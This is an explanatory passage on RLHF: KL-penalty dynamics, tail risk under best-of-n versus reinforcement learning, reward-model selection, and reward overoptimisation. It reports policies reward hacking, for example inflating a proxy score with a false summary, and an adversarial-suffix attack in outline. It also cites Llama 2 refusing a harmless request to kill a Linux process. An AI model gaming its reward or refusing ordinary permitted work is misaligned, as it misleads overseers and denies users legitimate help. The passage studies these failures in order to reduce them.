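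Wang and colleagues started from three separately trained policies with 1.7 billion parameters. They trained each policy further with each of the two reward models at three values of β, for a total of 18 runs of 400 steps each. The table shows how many more formatting elements per response these runs produced than the control.

| β | Final change | Time constant (steps) | Initial change per step |
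|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 7.4 | 42 | 0.150 |
| 0.005 | 6.0 | 28 | 0.122 |
| 0.01 | 3.9 | 17 | 0.137 |
| Log-log slope | −0.46 | −0.67 | −0.07 |
| Slope in theory | −1 | −1 | 0 |

A log-log slope of −1 means that doubling β halves the quantity, and a slope of 0 means that β has no effect. The initial change fits the theory well, but the final change does not. Reducing β from 0.01 to 0.0025 should have quadrupled the final change but did not quite double it. Its slope ranged from −0.59 to −0.24 across the three starting policies, never close to the predicted −1.

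Too few training steps cannot explain the shortfall, since 400 steps is more than nine times the longest time constant and the curves had levelled off. A limit on how much formatting fits in a response cannot explain it either, because policies with a smaller β produced more formatting, up to about 52 elements per response compared with 38.5 at the largest β.

Wang and colleagues conjecture that training itself holds the policy back, as if there were a second penalty of strength β₀ on top of β. Finite step sizes or the limits on each update might have this effect. Replacing β with β + β₀ in the formula leaves the initial speed unchanged and makes the final change less sensitive to β, as in the data. The best fit was β₀ = 0.0065. At β = 0.005, that would more than double the effective penalty and reduce the final change to 43% of its theoretical value. Adding this one parameter lowered the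 squared error from 648 to 172, close to the 165 achieved by fitting each curve separately. But Wang and colleagues proposed the second penalty after seeing the results, and estimates of β₀ from individual starting policies ranged from 0.0034 to 0.0186.

The conjecture did less well in a follow-up with 27 new runs, in which one reward model raised the scores for formatting and another lowered them by the same amount. A pull towards the starting point should resist both changes, but the best fit for β₀ was 0.0029 after the rise and zero after the cut. At β = 0.02, the policy removed about 90% as much formatting as the theory without β₀ predicts, but added only about a third as much as predicted. At β = 0.005, it removed and added about half as much as predicted.

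One possible reason is that the incentive changes as the policy changes. Wang and colleagues measured the incentive by how strongly formatting and the change in reward varied together among responses to the same prompt. At β = 0.02, this measure had doubled by step 400 after the cut, but had fallen to 68% of its starting value after the rise. It fell by as much in the control runs, so the added formatting did not cause the decline.

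The follow-up casts more doubt on the proposed explanation than on the original finding that the final change is too small. That finding comes from one small policy and one kind of change, but it matters for anyone choosing β. The penalty in the training code may not be the only thing that determines how far the policy moves, and reducing the penalty fourfold may have less than half the expected effect.

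### A high average and a reliable policy

Even a policy at the exact optimum can sometimes respond badly, because the objective averages scores. If we ignore the penalty, a policy whose responses all score 2 has the same objective value as one whose responses score 2.1 in 99 cases out of 100 and −7.9 in the other.

Scores also reflect how often labellers prefer an answer, not how much harm it would do. If labellers reject a dangerous answer 99.9% of the time, it scores 6.9 points below the alternative, however dangerous it is. Giving it instead of the alternative once in 1,000 responses lowers the policy's average score by only about 0.007.

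Best-of-n and reinforcement learning affect poor responses very differently, even when they move equally far from the reference policy. Best-of-16 moves 1.84 nats from the reference policy by the earlier formula, which *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves to be an upper bound when responses can tie. Suppose the reference policy's scores follow a normal distribution. The highest of 16 scores is then 1.77 standard deviations above the mean on average. A best-of-16 response scores below the reference policy's mean only if all 16 samples do, which has a probability of 1/2¹⁶, or 1 in 65,536.

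For reinforcement learning, the optimum multiplies the normal curve exp(−z²/2) by exp(z/β), which raises its mean by 1/β and leaves its width unchanged. The KL divergence from the original curve is 1/(2β²) nats, so at the same 1.84 nats as best-of-16, the mean rises by 1/β = 1.92. This is more than best-of-16 achieves, because the reinforcement learning optimum has the highest possible average at that divergence. But since the curve is no narrower, about 2.8% of it still lies below the old mean.

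For comparison, a third method discards the lowest-scoring 84% of the reference policy's responses and keeps the rest in their original proportions. The resulting policy also diverges from the reference policy by 1.84 nats.

| At a cost of 1.84 nats | Rise in average score | Share below the old mean | Share more than 3 standard deviations above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimum of reinforcement learning | 1.92 | 2.8% | 14% |
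| Best-of-16 | 1.77 | 0.0015% | 2.1% |
| Discarding the lowest 84% | 1.52 | 0% | 0.8% |

The optimal policy under reinforcement learning gets its high average reward from exceptional responses. It makes a response three standard deviations above the original mean reward 50 times as likely as before, while best-of-16 makes a response at most 16 times as likely. A response at the original mean keeps 16% of its probability under the optimal policy, compared with 0.05% under best-of-16.

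Out of a million responses, about 28,000 from the optimal policy would score below the old mean, compared with about 15 from best-of-16. To match best-of-16 on this measure, developers would have to reduce β from 0.52 to 0.24, which would bring the KL divergence to 8.7 nats. Real scores do not follow a normal distribution exactly, so the figures will differ in practice.

Some researchers therefore optimise a different quantity, such as conditional value at risk, which is the average score of the worst few per cent of outcomes. In the normal example, the worst 1% of the optimal policy's responses score an average of 0.75 standard deviations below the old mean, while the worst 1% of best-of-16's responses score an average of about half a standard deviation above it.

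### Why the last bad responses are hard to remove

The usual training method directly lowers the probability of a bad response only when the policy produces it. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* that these direct corrections become rarer as the policy improves. With 512 samples per step, as in the runs of Wang and colleagues, a kind of response with a probability of one in a million appears about once in 2,000 steps. In the other steps, its probability changes only indirectly, when training makes other responses more likely or similar ones less likely.

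Zhao and colleagues showed this with a very small language model that completed the phrase "This man is a" with at most two tokens. Because the outputs were so short, they could calculate the total probability of offensive completions exactly instead of estimating it from samples. With RLOO and PPO, the probability fell quickly at first and then hardly changed.

The paper's own method, RePULSe, trains a second model to find responses that score poorly but that the current policy is still fairly likely to give. Training then lowers the probability of these responses directly. In the small experiment, the probability of an offensive completion fell much further than with the other methods, and the average reward was almost the same.

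Zhao and colleagues also tested policies with 135 million and 1 billion parameters on a mixture of ordinary and adversarial prompts. They counted a response as bad if it scored below a fixed threshold, which they chose by reading examples and set low enough that most responses below it were plainly bad. This threshold missed some bad responses but avoided counting many that were only nonsensical or irrelevant. Where bad responses were already rare, RePULSe reduced them further than ordinary training did at the same average return (the score minus the KL penalty).

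The second model roughly doubles the computation needed for sampling, so RePULSe made half as many updates to the policy in these comparisons. That did little harm because training was close to convergence. With a weaker KL penalty, which slows convergence, ordinary training with twice the updates did much better. Zhao and colleagues also expect the search to become harder when the original policy rarely gives bad responses, since the second model then has few examples to learn from. Larger models probably give bad responses rarely.

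### Unfamiliar prompts

The formula for the optimal policy treats each prompt separately, but a single network has to respond to all of them. Training covers a limited set of prompts, and the network's behaviour on any others depends on how well it generalises. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning used 31,000 prompts, so a type of request that makes up one in 10,000 of what users send would appear about three times, and new uses of the model would not appear at all.

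Developers tend to assume that a rising reward means a better model, but the reward model learns from a closed set of preference data that does not match what end users do. *The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) counts this among the causes of what it calls objective mismatch. One of its examples is Llama 2's chat model, which refused to explain how to "kill a Linux process", an ordinary request to stop a computer program.

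The refusal alone does not show which part of the pipeline failed. A developer can find out by having the reward model score both the refusal and a normal answer. If the refusal scores higher, the reward model is at fault. If the normal answer scores higher, the reward model ranks the two correctly, and the policy has extended to this prompt the refusals it learned on prompts about real violence. Adding similar prompts to the reinforcement learning would probably correct this without new comparisons.

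Some users deliberately look for unfamiliar prompts. Zhao and colleagues imitated them with an automated attack that adds ten tokens to a prompt and changes those tokens step by step until a bad response becomes likely. They then drew 1,000 responses to each modified prompt and counted the attack as successful if at least one scored below the threshold. RePULSe appeared to lower the success rate, although the test used only ten prompts. The result suggests that some attacks work by making rare responses common, so removing those responses leaves fewer for an attacker to exploit.

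### What a guarantee for every response would need

The nonprofit Redwood Research made an early attempt at near-perfect reliability. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) chose the simple task of continuing a story by one sentence without injuring any character. They measured success by the average quality of the continuations and, separately, by the number of injuries that got through. They assumed that people could recognise every injury but could not check every output once the system was in use.

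Researchers trained a classifier to reject continuations that contained injuries, instead of retraining the policy. In a new test set of 100,033 passages, 2,447 described an injury, and the classifier missed two or three of these, depending on the version. It also rejected about a quarter of the harmless passages, but people rated the remaining continuations about as highly as unfiltered ones. Such a strict filter was practical because a story can continue in many harmless ways. Rejecting a quarter of good answers would do more harm with factual questions, since a question may have only one good answer.

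Two misses among the roughly 73,000 passages that the classifier accepted is a rate of one in 36,000. With so few misses, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 10,000 to one in 300,000. The test set also couldn't show whether one version was better than another, since the best and worst differed by a single passage. If people find no failures in n random samples, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. To show a rate below one in a million, they would have to check about three million responses and find no failures. At that rate, a billion responses could still include 1,000 failures.

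Random tests also cover only the kinds of prompt they sample. Contractors using a tool that suggested wording changes took 13 minutes on average to find an injury that the first classifier missed. Training the classifier on examples of this kind raised the average to 26 minutes. The remaining failures were mostly less blatant, such as a character meeting her father in the afterlife, which only implies that he has died. But the project fell short of its original aim, which Redwood Research later described as a system that, as far as the team could tell, never produced an injury.

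Training alone cannot guarantee that a policy will never give an unacceptable response, because it can make a response extremely unlikely but hardly ever impossible. A separate check on each finished response can exclude unacceptable ones, provided that it never passes one by mistake. Developers would then need a definition of what is acceptable, which comparisons do not supply, and proof that the check applies it correctly to every prompt, including those an attacker might write. They would also need a safe reply for prompts on which the check rejects every response. Ziegler and colleagues allowed 100 attempts for each prompt and counted the system as having lost the quality comparison if none passed.

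## Why a more accurate reward model can train a worse policy

Training a policy with every candidate reward model would cost too much, so developers usually pick the candidate with the highest accuracy on held-out pairs. They assume that this model will also supply good rewards during reinforcement learning, but the two tasks differ. Accuracy counts each pair in a fixed set once and depends only on which of the two responses scores higher. During training, the policy generates the responses and changes as it learns. The size of the score differences affects how fast it learns, and a scoring mistake can matter more over time because training makes an overrated response more common.

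An accurate reward model can still train a policy badly. Its scores for the policy's usual responses may be too close together for the policy to learn from, or its few mistakes may be in scoring the responses that the policy learns to produce more often.

### Scores that are too close together

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin et al.) starts from how PPO, RLOO and GRPO update a policy. Each response has a vector of changes to the policy's parameters that makes the response more likely. The update averages these vectors over the policy's own responses, each multiplied by the response's advantage. If the policy's usual responses to a prompt get nearly the same score, every advantage is close to zero and the policy hardly changes. Without the KL penalty, the length of the average update is at most the standard deviation of the scores times the root-mean-square length of the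 vectors.

The reward variance, the variance of the scores among the policy's own responses to a prompt, limits how fast the policy can improve. When it is low, the first update is small, and the paper proves that later updates cannot grow quickly because the objective is also flat around the starting point. The time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the reward variance to the power −1/3, so dividing the variance by 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times as long. The bound applies to true quality as well as to the reward model's score.

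High accuracy does not prevent this, because accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. For example, we can add a fourth summary, E, to the three summaries of the beach post. E is about something else, and the policy almost never produces it. Two made-up reward models score the four summaries as follows.

| Summary | Probability | Wide model: score | Wide model: advantage | Narrow model: score | Narrow model: advantage |
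|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | almost 0 | −1 | −1.175 | −1 | −1.967 |
| A | 0.70 | 0 | −0.175 | 0.96 | −0.007 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.325 | 0.98 | 0.013 |
| C | 0.05 | 1 | 0.825 | 1 | 0.033 |

Both models rank all four summaries correctly and use the range from −1 to 1. But the narrow model uses nearly all of that range to separate E from the rest. Its reward variance is 0.00013, compared with 0.082 for the wide model.

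Suppose each summary has its own adjustable parameter and a probability proportional to the exponential of that parameter. Exact policy-gradient training then changes each parameter at a rate equal to the summary's probability times its advantage. For C, the rate is 0.041 with the wide model and 0.0017 with the narrow one. The narrow model's advantages for A, B and C are all 1/25 as large as the wide model's, so the policy goes through the same sequence of probabilities but takes 25 times as long. With a KL penalty, the two models also have different optimal policies. When β = 0.1, the optimal policy produces C 97% of the time under the wide model and 7% under the narrow one.

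Developers could partly correct this by raising the learning rate or lowering β. With GRPO, the two models would have almost the same effect here, because GRPO divides the advantages by the group's standard deviation. But the spread of scores varies from prompt to prompt, so one learning rate cannot suit every prompt, and dividing by a tiny standard deviation magnifies random errors in the scores.

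Conversely, the paper proves that for any starting policy, there is a reward model that ranks almost every pair of responses wrongly, yet training on it still raises true quality quickly. This reward model scores one good response much higher than all the others, so the policy learns to produce that response. How long this takes depends on how likely the response was at the start.

Reward variance also depends on the policy. If a weaker policy often produced E, the narrow model would score E far below the other summaries, and the policy would quickly learn to avoid it. The best reward model for one policy can therefore be a poor choice for another.

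### An experiment with six reward models

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues measured true quality with a gold reward, the score of a separate, stronger reward model that stands in for human preference. The policy was a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, which they trained with RLOO for six passes over the prompts.

The researchers trained five of the reward models on different mixtures of on-policy pairs, in which the starting policy had generated both responses, and off-policy pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. They made the sixth by squeezing the gold reward's scores closer together without changing their order. They put all the scores on the same scale before comparing variances.

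| Reward model | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Squeezed gold reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the squeezed model raised the gold reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models did. For the first couple of passes, training on one of the learned reward models raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself. This may be because the gold reward has a lower variance than any of the five learned models (see the table).

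After one pass, the rise in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with off-policy accuracy. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the rise best, with a correlation of 0.94. The researchers calculated these figures from a handful of reward models, including one they built to be accurate but to improve the policy slowly. They acknowledge that the negative correlation with accuracy would not hold for every set of models.

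A reward model with high variance can still train a policy poorly if it is inaccurate. In a second experiment, the researchers trained several Pythia and Llama policies with four public reward models. One of these models had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in its own score, but it was inaccurate, and the gold reward did not rise correspondingly. In longer runs of the first experiment, the gold reward levelled off sooner under the learned models and sometimes fell. A fast but inaccurate reward model therefore has the greatest advantage in short training runs, which are common because developers often stop after a few passes to avoid that decline.

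### Errors that speed up training

Even with well-spread scores, a mistake in the ranking can sometimes help. In the example above, the wide model gives the best summary, C, the highest score. But the policy produces the mediocre summary, B, five times as often as C, so B's parameter at first rises at a rate of 0.081, twice as fast as C's. If the reward model wrongly gave B a score of 0, the same as A, B's parameter would fall, and C would gain on both A and B from the start.

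Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, prove that a policy can stall around mediocre responses for an arbitrarily long time, and that a reward model can prevent this by underrating those responses. The error helps only if the policy is more likely to produce the mediocre response than the best one. Other errors make little difference. For example, a bad response that already scores below the policy's average usually becomes less likely whatever its exact score is.

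According to the paper, errors on very rare responses are also harmless, but only for a limited training time. An error like the inflated score of summary D in the beach example may therefore have no effect in a short training run but a large effect if training continues for long enough.

Ordinary accuracy counts all of these mistakes equally. Shang and colleagues designed versions of the measure that give more weight to the harmful ones. Across Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, these usually correlated better with training results than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was still sometimes weak. The proofs assume a simplified policy, a single prompt and exact updates, so they are better evidence that helpful errors are possible than of how common they are.

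### Best-of-n and PPO

Best-of-n avoids most of these complications. It uses only the order of the scores, and the policy that generates the responses never changes. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for best-of-n. Accuracy should therefore predict the results of best-of-n better than those of reinforcement learning.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 1,865 prompts on subjects such as factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. For most prompts, a reward model has to score the one correct response above three incorrect ones. The team tested 113 reward models on the benchmark, then used each to pick the best of 16 responses to prompts from seven other benchmarks. The correlation between a model's accuracy on the benchmark and the quality of its picks was 0.87.

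They then ran PPO with 17 of the reward models. The starting policy had an average score of 54.1 on nine tasks, and a version trained with DPO on similar preference data scored 60.3. Very inaccurate reward models produced worse policies. But for reward models built on a close relative of the policy, accuracy stopped mattering above a fairly low level. Those with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies about as good as the DPO version.

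The reward model's starting language model and training prompts had a much larger effect. Some of the most accurate reward models had started from a different language model than the policy, or had learned from a different set of prompts, and policies trained with them did significantly worse. Changing the KL coefficient did not eliminate the difference. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own base model instead of downloading the finished reward model. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports a similar result for a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters. The reward model with the higher score on the original RewardBench did not always produce the better policy, and resistance to reward hacking (raising the score without raising quality) mattered more.

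Even for best-of-n, agreement measured across all responses can be misleading. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 rated four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores across all responses, but only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Most of the variation in both sets of scores was between prompts, and differences between prompts do not help anyone choose among responses to the same one. Picking the response GPT-5 rated highest achieved 21% of the improvement over random choice that a perfect judge would have achieved.

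Part of the problem was that GPT-5 used only about 20 different ratings, so two-thirds of pairs were tied. In a separate test with two responses per prompt, comparing them directly instead of rating each one raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21% to 61%. Landesberg tested only the selection of responses, but an algorithm such as RLOO also learns from differences between responses to the same prompt, so it would probably learn little from a judge that produces many ties.

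### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, compared two generative reward models that explain their verdicts and had similar accuracy on three benchmarks. RRM-32B chose correctly 74.7%, 88.5% and 65.1% of the time, and Qwen3-14B 74.1%, 87.9% and 65.2%. The researchers then used each model to train a copy of the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B also kept improving on tests of science, coding, instruction following and general conversation, but the average score of the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed on those tests.

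The researchers looked for the cause in the written explanations. In one example, a user says that their presentation went terribly and they froze in front of everyone. One response is sympathetic and offers advice in bullet points. The other explains the physiology of anxiety and tells the user to practise more. A judge that prefers the first response because of its bullet points chooses correctly, but a policy trained on its verdicts may learn to add bullet points instead of sympathy.

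Lai and colleagues counted such cases by having Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each pair and check whether the judge's explanation gave the same main reasons. On the HelpSteer3 benchmark, the reasons did not match in 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's. The gap was similar or larger on the other two benchmarks.

Rewarding a reasoning judge for each correct verdict, the usual way to train one, can increase the share of correct verdicts it reaches for the wrong reasons. On HelpSteer3, this training raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 74.1% to 75.5%, but it also raised that share from 40.0% to 46.9%. R-Align, the proposed fix, rewards the judge only if the verdict is correct and a second model finds that the explanation matches the reference. It raised accuracy to 76.3% and reduced the share with the wrong reasons to 29.2%.

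| Judge used to train the policy | Policy's average score, 8-billion-parameter judge | Policy's average score, 14-billion-parameter judge |
|---|---|---|
| No further training of the judge | 58.1 | 59.1 |
| Rewarded for correct verdicts | 57.6 | 59.4 |
| R-Align | 59.7 | 61.7 |

The policy scored 53.9 before training. The other judges raised its score by 3.7 to 5.5 points, and R-Align added about two more. Its gains came mostly from open-ended conversation. With the smaller judge, the policy's score on precise instruction following fell from 32.0 to 26.9.

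Across the judges in the study, a judge's accuracy correlated only weakly with its policy's final score (0.22 to 0.38, depending on the benchmark). Counting a verdict as correct only if its reasons were also right raised the correlation to between 0.92 and 0.96. With so few judges, the one whose policy collapsed probably strongly influenced these figures. The method also depends on Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote the reference explanations and checked the judges against them, and a written explanation may not show what determined a verdict. Whether or not the explanations are right, two judges with almost identical accuracy led to different outcomes.

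### Judges that reason and judges that only answer

If bad reasons make a judge unreliable, a judge that gives no reasons might sometimes train a better policy. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared judges that reason before giving a verdict with judges that give only the verdict, in creative writing and using Qwen3 models for every role. A 32-billion-parameter "gold" judge learned to predict which of two Reddit stories had more votes, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. It then labelled pairs of stories for training smaller judges of both kinds, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

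At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often on a fixed set of human-written stories. The researchers then used both kinds of judge to train policies with online DPO. In this method, the current policy writes pairs of new stories, the judge picks the better story in each pair, and the policy is trained on those choices with the DPO loss.

The gold judge compared the resulting policies, and the researchers converted these comparisons into Elo ratings. In seven of eight matched settings, the policy trained with the answer-only judge reached a higher peak rating; the exception was the smallest policy. The average lead across all eight was 126 points, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about 67% of comparisons. The 95% interval for the lead excluded zero in five of the settings, but these intervals do not account for variation between repeated training runs.

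More training could also make a reasoning judge more accurate but worse for training a policy. One 4-billion-parameter judge's accuracy rose from 79.2% after 250 steps to 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version trained the better policy.

Reward variance cannot explain these results as it explained the slow training with squeezed scores, because online DPO uses only the judge's choice, not the size of a score difference. Raychev and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the reasoning judges may have learned arguments that work for human-written stories but not for the policy's. The judges' training rewarded only the final verdict, as did the training that gave Qwen3-14B more wrong reasons in *R-Align*.

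The study also doesn't show that reasoning itself is harmful. The answer-only judges were trained by supervised fine-tuning and the reasoning judges by GRPO, so they differed in training as well as output. The gold judge and the answer-only judges may also share preferences that human readers don't have, because the gold judge gives verdicts without reasoning, belongs to the same model family and supplied the training labels. A different Qwen3 model compared 80 pairs of stories from the two kinds of policy and preferred the answer-only story in 42, close to half. In one setting, the gold judge rated the best answer-only policy highly even though 94% of that policy's stories began with the same line. The results come only from creative writing and online DPO, and may not apply to factual questions or to PPO.

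### Better tests of accuracy

Accuracy still matters. The least accurate reward models trained poor policies in *RewardBench 2*, and the inaccurate public model in the Pythia and Llama experiments did poorly despite its high variance. The pairs that developers test on may be part of the problem. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) found that among the top reward models, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to produce worse policies. They kept accuracy as a measure but replaced the test pairs. Their benchmark uses 16,038 votes by visitors to Chatbot Arena, who wrote their own prompts and compared responses from 20 leading language models. It also includes 2,555 prompts with checkable answers, each with 32 responses from a single model, so a reward model has to tell apart responses that may be very similar.

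Frick and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with each of several reward models and had Chatbot Arena visitors vote on the resulting models, then checked which of their measures predicted those votes. This is stronger evidence than a gold reward because people judged the final policies. But Lai and colleagues point out that the fine-tuning used DPO on a fixed set of responses, so the experiment could not show how well a reward model works when the policy keeps changing.

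Another option is to test the reward model on the policy's latest responses, but a checker's measured accuracy can fall because the policy has improved. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) shows this with school mathematics problems, where a solution succeeds only if the answer is right and in the required format. One part of the checker scored only the format. Before policy training, it gave a successful solution a higher score than a failed one 92% of the time. After training, this fell to 51%, about the same as guessing, because 98% of solutions had the right format and almost all the remaining failures were wrong answers in the right format, which a format checker cannot detect. It still recognised 99.5% of the solutions with the wrong format. A developer who retrained the checker on the latest solutions would have few examples of bad formatting. The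 paper recommends testing each part of a checker on the failures it is meant to catch, and keeping old examples of those failures for when the policy no longer produces them.

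## When the reward model's score rises and quality falls

During training, developers can track the proxy reward, the average score the reward model gives the policy's responses. They cannot track true quality in the same way, because measuring it requires new human judgements or a stronger judge. Overoptimisation is the stage of training when the proxy reward keeps rising but true quality falls. It usually follows a stage in which both rise.

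The reward model scores summary D of the beach post, the rare one that wrongly mentions swimming, at 8. Suppose that labellers who noticed the mistake would have given it −1. The table shows the exact optimum as the KL coefficient β gets smaller.

| β | KL divergence (nats) | Share of D | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | 0.1% | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 4% | 1.09 | 0.74 |
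| 1.5 | 0.66 | 12% | 1.85 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 3.46 | 56% | 5.13 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 6.88 | 99.7% | 7.99 | −0.99 |

At first the good summaries B and C gain enough probability to outweigh the harm from D, so quality rises. Then D takes probability from them, and quality falls. A developer who saw only the proxy reward would think the policy with β = 0.5 was the best of the five, although it is the worst.

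### Overfitting, reward hacking and low scores

A model overfits when it improves on its training examples but gets worse on new examples of the same task. An overoptimised policy can get higher scores from the reward model even on new prompts. Lambert explains that the policy has improved at the task it was given, getting high scores, but that this task differs from satisfying users.

A reward model that has overfitted its comparisons gives the policy more mistakes to exploit. Lambert describes a 2022 experiment in which Anthropic researchers split their preference data in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained a policy with one model and scored it with the other. After about 150,000 training samples, the policy's score kept rising on the first model but not on the second. This check can reveal errors that come from the particular comparisons in one half, but not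 a bias that labellers showed throughout the data, because both models would learn it.

Reward hacking is a way of raising the score and overoptimisation is a stage of training, so the first can occur without the second. At β = 2, the policy in the table produces the false summary about 40 times as often as the reference policy. This is reward hacking, but the policy's average quality has still improved. Many researchers do not separate the terms. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists overoptimisation among the synonyms and close relatives of reward hacking.

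A policy can also respond badly because it has had too little training. The reward model then gives its responses low scores, and more training or a smaller β may help. Either change would make an overoptimised policy worse.

### Why high scores attract errors

A reward model's score is the true quality of a response plus an error. The errors might average zero over all responses, but they average above zero among the highest-scoring ones. A high score can come from high quality or from a positive error, and most of the top responses have some of both.

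Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the simplest case, in which quality and error are independent and both follow a normal distribution. If a response scores s points above average, its expected quality is above average by

s · Var(quality) / ( Var(quality) + Var(error) )

Suppose quality and error both have a standard deviation of 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of 1.41, and the highest-scoring of 16 responses is expected to score 2.50 points above average. Half of that is error, so the expected gain in quality is 1.25. With a perfect reward model, it would be 1.77.

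In this simple case, a higher score always means higher expected quality, so harder selection never lowers quality, although part of the effort is wasted and the score rises by more than quality does. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that an error that is the same for every response does no harm, because it leaves the ranking unchanged. Quality can fall only if the errors are larger or more favourable among the responses that optimisation makes more common.

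The reward model's score can rise while quality falls when optimisation produces responses unlike those in the comparisons. Gao and colleagues give the example of length. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may have learned to prefer longer answers at any length, and the policy can lengthen its answers past the point where readers benefit.

A reward model's score rising while quality falls is an instance of Goodhart's law. In the 1970s, the economist Charles Goodhart observed, in writing about monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". A reward model's scores track quality among the responses that labellers compared, but training changes which responses the language model gives, so the scores may stop tracking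 quality.

However, the law does not determine how quality will change. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, average quality under best-of-n has at most one turning point as n grows, so it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise then fall, or fall then rise. Only experiments can show which of these happens with real reward models.

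### Measuring the rise and fall

Tracing the curve with human judges would take a great many labels, because the differences are small and researchers have to measure them at many points. Gao and colleagues replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one from the InstructGPT study. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers kept a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

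The researchers optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either PPO or best-of-n, and recorded the gold reward along the way. The gold reward first rose and then fell. To describe the curves, they wrote d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy and set the gold reward at the start to zero:

Best-of-n: gold reward = d · (α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: gold reward = d · (α − β log d)

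Here α and β are constants fitted to the data separately for each method, and this β is not the KL coefficient. The constant α describes how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β describes how strongly it then declines.

With α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold reward for best-of-n is 0.75 at d = 1 and peaks at 1 when d = 2, or 4 nats. It falls back to 0.75 at d = 3 and to zero at d = 4, or 16 nats, where the selected responses are no better than random ones. In general, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. Best-of-n reaches 4 nats by choosing from about 147 responses and 16 nats by choosing from about 24 million, so few developers would ever get far past the peak by this method.

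The curve for reinforcement learning falls more gradually. The gold reward peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at e times that distance, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. Gao and colleagues note that the formula probably fails close to the starting point, where it gives an infinite slope.

The researchers chose both formulas for their fit to the data, not because a theory predicted them. But the best-of-n formula passed a strong test. The researchers proposed it after seeing results up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted the gold reward up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

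Larger proxies gave higher peaks. For reinforcement learning, the same α fitted proxies of every size, and only β shrank as the proxy grew. Gao and colleagues suggest that α reflects random noise in the proxy's scores and that β reflects its failures on unfamiliar responses. If so, larger reward models did better mainly because they were more reliable on responses unlike their training data.

More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, proxies of all sizes were hardly better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times did not improve the gold reward, while using four times as many comparisons improved it substantially.

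Policy size mattered less than the researchers had expected. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold reward than the 1.2-billion-parameter policy and gained less from training, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold rewards was almost the same. A larger policy did not seem to exploit the proxy's errors any sooner, though the researchers compared only two sizes.

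The same KL divergence, in nats, can reflect different amounts of optimization in the two methods. Best-of-n picks from the starting policy's own responses, so its KL divergence grows only with log n. In reinforcement learning (PPO), each update builds on the one before, and the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Much of that change in the policy may have no effect on the reward. PPO therefore needed far more nats than best-of-n, both to raise the gold reward and to lower it. Plots of gold reward against proxy reward looked much more alike for the two methods, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

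Almost none of these runs used a KL penalty, because the penalty had widened the gap between proxy and gold reward in a separate test. Methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model can also overoptimise.

The experiment measures how far a proxy departs from the gold model that labelled its data. No person judged the responses, so it doesn't measure how the gold model differs from people. Gao and colleagues also warn that reward models may share errors. If the proxy and the gold model both overrate a response, the gold reward rises even though a reader would see no improvement, so quality could start to fall earlier than the curves suggest.

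### How much optimisation the comparisons can support

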